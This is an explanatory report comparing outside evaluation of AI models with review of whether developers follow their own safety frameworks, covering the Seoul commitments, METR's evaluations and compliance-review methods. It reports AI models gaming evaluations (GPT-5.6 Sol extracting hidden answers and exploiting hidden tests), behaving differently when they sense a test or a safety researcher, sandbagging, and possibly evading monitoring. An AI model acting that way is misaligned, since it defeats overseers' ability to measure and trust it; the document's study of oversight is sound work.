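# External Model Evaluation and External Review of Whether AI Developers Follow Their Own Safety Frameworks

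## The Seoul pledge and the three things outsiders can examine

In external model evaluation, a body other than the developer tests what an AI model can do. In adherence review, outsiders examine the developer itself to check whether it did what its own published safety policy says. People easily confuse the two because both bring outsiders into an AI company's work, but a company can let many outside teams test its models without showing anyone whether its staff followed the policy.

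Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The pledge mentions both checks, as well as the question of whether a company's safety policy is good enough to begin with.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out which risks the developer looks for, the level of model ability at which the developer will act (a capability threshold), and what it will then do. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025, under names such as Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) and Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind). The frameworks differ a good deal. METR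 found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (the company's example is an undergraduate science degree) to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For this level of ability, Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (filters for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, a continuing search for jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its safeguards), and security measures.

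Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and some of the changes are substantial. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. Someone checking adherence in 2025 and again in late 2026 would therefore be checking different commitments.

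Developers also decide for themselves when a model has reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic reported meeting its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based that finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can do little to check such a judgment from published documents.

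### Who signed, and what they owe

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, the same day the UK government last changed the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud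 had not signed when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, checked in November 2025.

The pledge is voluntary, and its text contains no penalty and names no enforcer. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it in the official announcement but added that regulation would have to accompany it. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies have also made newer voluntary pledges. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the US president on a plan that includes independent audits.

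The Seoul pledge lists its signatories' commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, they commit to assess risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, plan safeguards, and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model at all. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they were to publish a safety framework showing how they had done this.

By December 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published the frontier safety framework they had pledged. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing published (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories.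 However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credits Zhipu, now z.AI, with a published framework. The organisations may differ on what they accept as a framework.

The same indicator shows why adherence is hard to assess. The Institute rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI "substantially implemented" based on the companies' own answers to a survey. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it found the extent of implementation unclear.

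### What commitment VIII requires

The last of the pledge's eight paragraphs covers outside checking. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text. Signatories undertake to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models and systems, the adequacy of their safety framework, and "their adherence to that framework". The text lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples of external actors.

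Commitment VIII requires a signatory only to explain whatever arrangements it has for involving outsiders, and the words "if at all" allow for a company that has none. A signatory would fully meet the commitment by publishing a statement that outside laboratories test its models, that two professors commented on a draft of its framework, and that nobody outside the company checks whether it follows that framework.

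It is harder to judge a company that says nothing about outside checks on its adherence. The company could argue that it had nothing to explain because no outsiders were involved. The better reading is probably that it must still say so, because the paragraph belongs to a group of commitments about transparency, and readers cannot otherwise tell whether a check never happened or was not reported. But no body exists to interpret the text, so each signatory decides for itself.

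Commitment VIII imposes a lighter duty than the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, under which a listed company either follows a provision of the code or gives its reasons for departing from it. Commitment VIII doesn't require any outside involvement, so a signatory without an outside check of its adherence need not give a reason or say whether it plans to arrange one. A single consultation with academics would count as involvement.

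Even so, it would be useful for a company to say plainly that no one checks, because customers and legislators could then compare companies on that point. When the pledge came out, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A year later, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which Garfinkel co-wrote, said that it often remains unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks.

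Commitments VI and VII do not fully fill this gap. In commitment VI, the signatories promise to adhere to the first five commitments, but the means it lists are internal: governance frameworks, assigned roles and sufficient resources. In commitment VII, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

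Under commitment VII, therefore, the company reports on itself and decides what falls under the exceptions. Those exceptions do not apply to commitment VIII, and a company would find it hard to argue that disclosing whether anyone checks that it follows its safety framework would reveal a trade secret.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting without external verification as the only accountability mechanism in such pledges. That is a fair description of the Seoul text, but it doesn't hold for every company's own policy. Homewood and colleagues record that Anthropic and G42 had already committed by May 2025 to commission outside compliance reviews.

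In the preamble, signatories also affirm external red-teaming of "frontier AI models and systems", in which outsiders deliberately attack a system to find its faults, as a current best practice. Commitment I has companies consider the results of external evaluations, "as appropriate", when they assess risk. The pledge therefore mentions outside work on models in the preamble and in commitments I and VIII, but mentions outside work on adherence only in commitment VIII. A company that reports a large red-teaming programme is giving readers information about its models, not about whether it follows its framework.

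### Three checks

Each of the three objects in commitment VIII calls for its own kind of check.

| Check | Definition | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| External model evaluation | An outside body tests what a model can do, tends to do, or will do under pressure from a user. | How capable is this model of causing severe harm, and how does it behave? | Access to the model, and results from tests on it |
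| Adequacy review | An outside body judges whether a safety framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. | Is the promise good enough? | The framework, criteria to judge it by, and knowledge of the threats and of how well safeguards work |
| Adherence review | An outside body checks whether a developer did what its own safety framework says. | Did the developer keep the promise? | The framework, internal records, interviews with staff, and the technical systems themselves |

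Anthropic's weapons threshold shows how the three questions differ. An evaluator would test whether the model helps someone with an undergraduate degree towards a biological weapon, perhaps by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. An adherence reviewer could ignore the biology and check whether the classifiers were running on the relevant dates, who was exempt from them and who approved the exemptions. Anthropic commits to classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, and an adequacy reviewer would ask whether that is robust enough.

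The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A developer may follow a weak framework exactly or neglect a strong one. A worrying test result does not show that the developer broke its commitments, because frameworks are meant to set out what happens after such a result. A reassuring result also does not show that the developer ran its own tests on schedule.

Evaluation covers only part of the first item in commitment VIII, the risks of models and systems. Risk also depends on who can use a model and how well its safeguards hold. Some developers now publish a risk report, a written argument about the overall level of risk, which outsiders can review separately.

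Some of the evidence is harder to get than the rest. Outsiders can judge a framework's adequacy largely from published documents, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this by scoring frameworks on each of a set of criteria. Evaluators need access to a model, which a developer can grant without opening its files, but reviewers checking adherence need the files themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as still limited because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce, and standardised external audits are lacking.

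Writers use different terms for adherence review. Homewood and colleagues call it a compliance review and deliberately avoid the word "audit", because audits tend to follow a more formal or standardised process, often test compliance with a legal obligation, and typically give a higher level of assurance. Assurance here means justified confidence for people who cannot see the evidence themselves.

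### First, second and third parties

Auditors sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. Anthropic did this in October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, and published its findings. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. The company judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval to six months in the next version of the policy.

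That was candid, and few outsiders could have discovered a three-day delay. But the same company chose what to look for, decided how serious the delay was and then changed the rule. Readers could not know whether the list of lapses was complete.

A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in the organisation, usually a customer. For example, a bank might inspect an AI developer's security before buying its services. The bank may be thorough, but it checks what matters to it and has no particular reason to publish its findings.

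A third party is independent of the organisation and of those who deal with it. Homewood and colleagues argue that such a reviewer can reassure people inside a company as well as outside it, since board members and staff on other projects may also know little about how the company applies its framework. Independence is a matter of degree, because under a voluntary scheme the developer generally chooses and pays the reviewer.

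Anthropic's current policy provides for regular internal reviews of how the company implements it, and for a third-party review about once a year of whether the company kept the main procedural commitments. The third-party review does not assess "substantive outcomes".

"External actors" in commitment VIII is broader than "third party". A signatory could cite an inspection by a large customer, or by a government that buys its models, as one by an external actor, even if no independent reviewer had looked at its records.

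## External model evaluation and what its results can show

Most outside evaluations follow the same steps. The evaluator and the developer agree on what to test and on what terms, and the developer gives access. The evaluator then chooses tasks, tries to draw out the model's best performance and scores the results. Someone compares the scores with a threshold, the developer comments on a draft, and either the evaluator or the developer publishes the results. This section uses two evaluations from 2026 as examples. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published a summary in June. In September, METR (2026) published another on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

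### Scope, contract and access

METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends). METR also said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

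The terms differed between the two companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR did its Opus 5.5 work under an unpaid agreement. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

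An evaluator can avoid a contract by waiting until a model is public. METR lists fifteen model evaluations, three of which, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no company. The security firm Gray Swan tests new releases on its own benchmarks and had published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by December 2026. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Such an evaluator needs nobody's permission to publish, but it starts after the public already has the model. It also has only a customer's access to the model unless the developer has released the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

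How much an evaluator can see depends on the level of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations (the values the network computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

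METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than a customer gets, but well short of white-box access. Through OpenAI's programming interface, it could use the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and it could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testing without safeguards can reveal abilities that refusals hide, since a model that declines a question about pathogens may well know the answer. The chain of thought can show an evaluator that a model has guessed it is being tested or is planning to cheat. An evaluator with white-box access, which includes the weights, could also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

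Developers have security reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. In a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks of giving such access, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the work is over. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They recommend established security principles, such as giving each person only the access the task needs, for a limited time. That is sensible, but time limits, such as the ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5, also reduce what an evaluator can find.

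### Tasks, elicitation and scoring

Some tasks measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from tests of specific capabilities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe a propensity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell these scenarios from real use.

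METR's work on Opus 5.5 was mainly about capability. One of its five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning on a set of rated arguments.

The evaluator then has to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. This can mean trying different prompts, allowing more attempts, or giving the model better tools and a better harness, the software that lets it run commands and act over many steps. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. Without such help, an outside evaluator may underestimate the model because it doesn't know the product well enough.

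Scoring was the hardest part of that evaluation. A model's time horizon is the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

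The horizon estimate depends on what counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
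|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the evaluator's choices.

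Safeguard scores must be interpreted with similar care. Gray Swan reports a 5.7% chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt. The chance is higher for someone who can keep trying.

### Thresholds, comments and publication

METR nevertheless did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Because those scores came from the company under evaluation, this part of the judgment was less independent than the testing.

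Anthropic made the comparison for Opus 5.5 itself. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's researchers and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". The card also includes METR's summary. A hurried reader could take the quoted statement to mean that METR had confirmed the model was below the threshold, but METR had said explicitly that it was not trying to do this. Seven weeks later, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold. No test of Opus 5.5 could have settled that finding, because it rested on expectations for future models.

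Developers usually see a draft before publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text on Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the draft only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

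According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI has since issued principles for assessors that include giving the company time to fix the problems they find before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because publishing a working attack helps attackers. The delay can also mean that the published report describes faults the developer has already corrected.

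Confidentiality can remove much of what a reader would want to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence as well as models. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### From failed tasks to a missing ability

Developers and regulators often want to know that a model cannot do something. A test can directly establish that a model has an ability if the model completes a task without cheating. Failing a set of tasks is weaker evidence, because it shows that the model lacks the ability only if the tasks represent that ability, the evaluator drew out the model's full performance, the tested model is the one people will use, and it behaved in the test as it would elsewhere.

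*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes reading AI safety evaluations like any scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure skill at puzzles. Either test could therefore miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

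Testing a model too few times can also mislead evaluators. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. After a hundred failures in a hundred attempts, the corresponding rate is about 3%, which may still be enough for someone who can try hundreds of times and recognise a success. These figures hold only for the prompts and tools the evaluator used, and a better harness could change the rate substantially. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found weak elicitation in some of its own tests.

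Longer access would help, but it won't solve the problem on its own. As models improve, evaluators need tasks that would take a skilled person weeks, and these are expensive to build and slow to run. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

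The tested model may also differ from the released one. Hurel and colleagues note that pre-release evaluators typically work on development checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model that the developer may continue to train. METR, however, did have the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator without the weights generally has to trust the developer that the model behind the interface is the promised one, though statistical checks can help. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a method from psychological testing that estimates both the properties of each test question, such as its difficulty, and the traits of whoever answers. Using eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, they showed that the method can detect a change of model behind an interface. It can also detect naive sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms without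 much skill at hiding it, but may well miss more skilful sandbagging.

### Models that recognise a test or a tester

In October 2025, Fortune reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception in tests were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. This awareness has since increased in newer models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

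Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

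In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the test had a large effect, which went one way when the stated purpose was correct and the other way when it was wrong.

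*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments whose results also conflict. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often models acted covertly, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Evaluators therefore have reason to distrust a result if the model was aware of the test, but they can't assume that it would behave worse in real use and adjust the result accordingly.

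A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that the research organisation Transluce released in August 2026, gave Claude models 280 user identities. Seventy were prominent people in AI, and another seventy had invented names but the same employers as those people. The rest were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the general public. The researchers supplied each identity through an e-mail address and a short memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally shows the model a logged-in user's address.

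The model was asked the same questions under every user identity, about 100 in each set-up, across four kinds of task. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Its responses to these tasks should not depend on who the user is.

On average, the effects were small. With prominent AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individual effects were larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8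 of the 10 with the largest effects. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and think it was almost certainly an accident of training.

Zhong and colleagues then tested 24 models from six families and found that 22 were less confident about their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials and a possible test in 1.5%, so an evaluator who read the chain of thought would have missed nearly all of this effect.

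Tests full of invented names and companies may therefore miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An evaluator's own identity may also affect the results. On the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the second-largest effect came from an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but the same identity ranked 37th on Claude. An evaluator could run the same tests from several accounts and compare the results.

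The study does not show models hiding dangerous abilities from testers. Apart from the borderline requests, it mostly measured models' self-reports and grading, and it acknowledges that it did not measure performance on critical tasks. In a pilot, several tasks that were more objective showed no effect, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained cheating.

### What developers use outside assessors for

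In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described three functions that third-party assessments serve for its members.

- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusion about safety.
- **Robustness.** The assessor tests the developer's safety claims with different methods of its own choosing.
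- **Supplementation.** The assessor adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example in a highly specialised or classified field.

METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 mostly served robustness, since METR used its own tasks. Confirmation comes closest to checking whether a developer follows its safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum says confirmation includes checking whether a developer's evaluations "match internal requirements", which could come from a safety framework. But confirmation covers only the developer's testing and risk assessment, while a framework also contains promises about security, staff responsibilities and decisions. The Forum says its report does not cover broader AI auditing or assessments of regulatory compliance. Hurel and colleagues likewise separate model evaluation from conformity assessment, which checks deployed systems against a particular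 sector's requirements.

The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. To repeat a test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. Results may also vary because a model can give different answers to the same question. Reviewing documents is easier, but documents describe how the developer intended a system to work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

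### What a perfect evaluation would leave unknown

An evaluator with the weights, unlimited time and flawless elicitation could find that a model is well below every threshold in its developer's framework, but not whether the developer ran its own required tests on time. For example, examining the model would not have revealed the three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed in 2024.

The same applies to safeguards. An evaluator can attack a model's filters and find that they work that week. But staff may already have been using the model inside the company for a month, and the evaluator could learn only from the company's logs whether the filters and security measures were running when that use began. METR had to rely on OpenAI's account of incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. It took OpenAI's openness about them as a good sign, but warned that a conventional pre-release evaluation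 cannot establish whether future models have merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

A framework may also specify who must approve a release and what they must read first. Testing the model cannot show whether that person saw the results before approving the release, or whether a colleague objected. To find out, an outsider would need the records of the decision and interviews with the people who made it.

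## Adherence review and how compliance with a framework is measured

Homewood and colleagues define an adherence review as an assessment by an independent external party of whether an AI company complies with its own safety framework. This differs from a regulator's check on whether the company obeys a statute, although the methods may be much the same.

If a company promises a weak safeguard and installs it, the reviewer should find that the company complied. An adequacy review assesses whether the safeguard is strong enough. Homewood and colleagues take that review to cover both the framework and how the company implements it.

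The wording of a promise can make adherence hard to separate from adequacy. Suppose a company promises to filter dangerous requests and installs a filter that catches one in ten. An adherence reviewer could record that the filter was running, while an adequacy reviewer would object that it catches too few. But if the company had promised an "effective" filter, the adherence reviewer would also have to judge how well it works.

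Before starting, the reviewer must also decide which version of the framework applies, what period the review covers, and which commitments it includes. Anthropic's yearly third-party review covers only the main procedural commitments in its policy, so a clean result would not show whether Anthropic followed the others.

### Model risk and compliance in an invented case

A hypothetical developer, Tarn Labs, has two rules in its framework. Before each release, staff must test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches the threshold, they must turn on filters before releasing it.

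| | Tarn followed its framework | Tarn broke its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model below the threshold | Staff ran the test, recorded a low score and released the model without filters. | Staff skipped the test to meet a launch date. The model turned out to be harmless. |
| Model above the threshold | Staff ran the test, recorded a high score and turned on the filters before release. | Staff recorded a high score but released the model a week before the filters were ready. |

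An outside evaluator can find out which row Tarn is in by testing the model, but needs Tarn's records to find out which column. When staff skipped the test on a harmless model, an evaluator would have reported a reassuring result even though Tarn broke its framework, and the next model Tarn releases without the test may be dangerous. When staff turned on the filters for a dangerous model, Tarn followed its framework, but anyone who gets past the filters can use a model that could help them make a weapon. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how good the filters are, which is a question of adequacy.

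The table covers only cases where Tarn's test gives the right answer. Suppose instead that staff run the test properly but it underestimates the model's dangerous ability, so they release the model without filters. If the second rule applies whenever a model has that ability, Tarn broke it without knowing, but if the rule applies only when Tarn determines that the model has the ability, Tarn complied.

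Anthropic's current policy uses the second kind of wording in places. For example, a model counts as "highly capable" if "we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automating AI research. Under a rule like that, an honest mistake about the model is not a breach, and the reviewer can examine only how the company reached its conclusion.

### Which commitments a reviewer can check

Commitments that specify a date or a number are the easiest to check. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A reviewer needs only the publication dates and a distribution list to check both.

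A deadline can be hard to apply if it is unclear when it starts to run. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of certain internal models "within 30 days of determining" that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a slow decision delays publication without breaking the rule.

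The starting point of a deadline can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic reworded a goal about Claude's constitution, the public document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The company had planned to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the goal is part of a roadmap that it does not treat as a hard commitment.

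An if-then commitment has a condition and a required action, and one may be much easier to check than the other. Under its current policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, must explicitly approve the risk report. A reviewer could check the minutes for both approvals, but would find it harder to establish whether the argument had played a major role.

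Other duties rest almost entirely on judgment. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not put its ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A reviewer could check how many days Anthropic took to act and who judged the remaining risk acceptable, but would need definitions of "promptly" and "acceptable" to find a breach, and the policy did not supply them.

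A clause that says a company "may" do something does not require it to act. For example, if Anthropic confirms a staff report of noncompliance and finds that it involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". A reviewer can check whether the board was told, but the company complies with the public notice clause whether or not it gives notice.

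In the same policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what its risk reports describe or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A company with such a clause can drop a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change later. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but whether it has done so is again a matter of judgment.

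Homewood and colleagues found similar wording at other companies. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", and Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially". They suggest replacing optional clauses with conditions. A company that now "may" consult outside experts could specify when it must do so. One that expects its security measures to change could name the sources it will follow and the person responsible for acting on them. They warn that without such detail, a review could become a box-ticking exercise because the commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour.

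Some vagueness in a framework may be justified. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to using 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a duty to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. The newer duty reflects the danger better, since an attacker will not stop at 1%. But checking it requires estimating how hard an imagined attacker would try, whereas a reviewer could have checked the old figure against computing records.

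### Three ways to measure compliance

The reviewer then has to turn the text into something measurable. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods.

The simplest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, whether as pass or fail, by degree of compliance (such as "partially compliant"), or by the reviewer's degree of confidence that the company complied. This costs little, and readers can compare the results directly with the framework. But reviewers may interpret the same commitment differently. One of the paper's examples is a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's capabilities. One reviewer might pass a company that e-mailed a single professor, while another might expect a panel of specialists and a written response to their comments.

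With the second method, the company or a firm it hires translates the framework into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures. It first sets an objective for each commitment, then lists the controls that should achieve it. In Homewood and colleagues' example, the objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the company deploys the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The table below gives their five hypothetical controls, with examples of evidence a reviewer might ask for.

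| Control | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Two team members are designated safety-case monitors | Organisation chart, and interviews with both people |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol, messages from a past incident, and a practice run |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of feedback tickets, traced from receipt to decision |
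| Staff review the threat model every quarter | Dated notes from each review |
| Staff hold a safety-case meeting after each release | Release dates compared with meeting notes |

In an adherence review, the assessor tests a random sample of controls for each objective and reports any deviations or uncertainty. A finding of non-compliance identifies something specific the company can fix. Financial auditors work similarly, so the company can draw on existing standards and expertise.

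However, a company could pass all five tests and still have an inaccurate safety case. The two monitors, for example, might be appointed but never read it. A company that translates its promise into undemanding controls will also find them easy to pass. The reviewer should therefore check whether the controls cover the original promise before testing whether staff carry them out. Homewood and colleagues add that controls can be expensive to design and that rigid ones may make it harder to respond to new risks.

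The third method measures the maturity of a process, meaning how well established and reliable it is. Software developers often use this approach, though organisations rarely use it to assess compliance. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

1. **Reactive.** The company makes few forecasts or none.
2. **Repeatable.** It has described the process and repeats its forecasts, for example every quarter. Managers sometimes use them.
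3. **Defined and managed.** Staff follow a full process consistently, and forecasts feed into all management decisions on preparedness.
4. **Sustained.** The company tracks the accuracy of its forecasts, takes regular outside feedback and updates forecasts when new information arrives.
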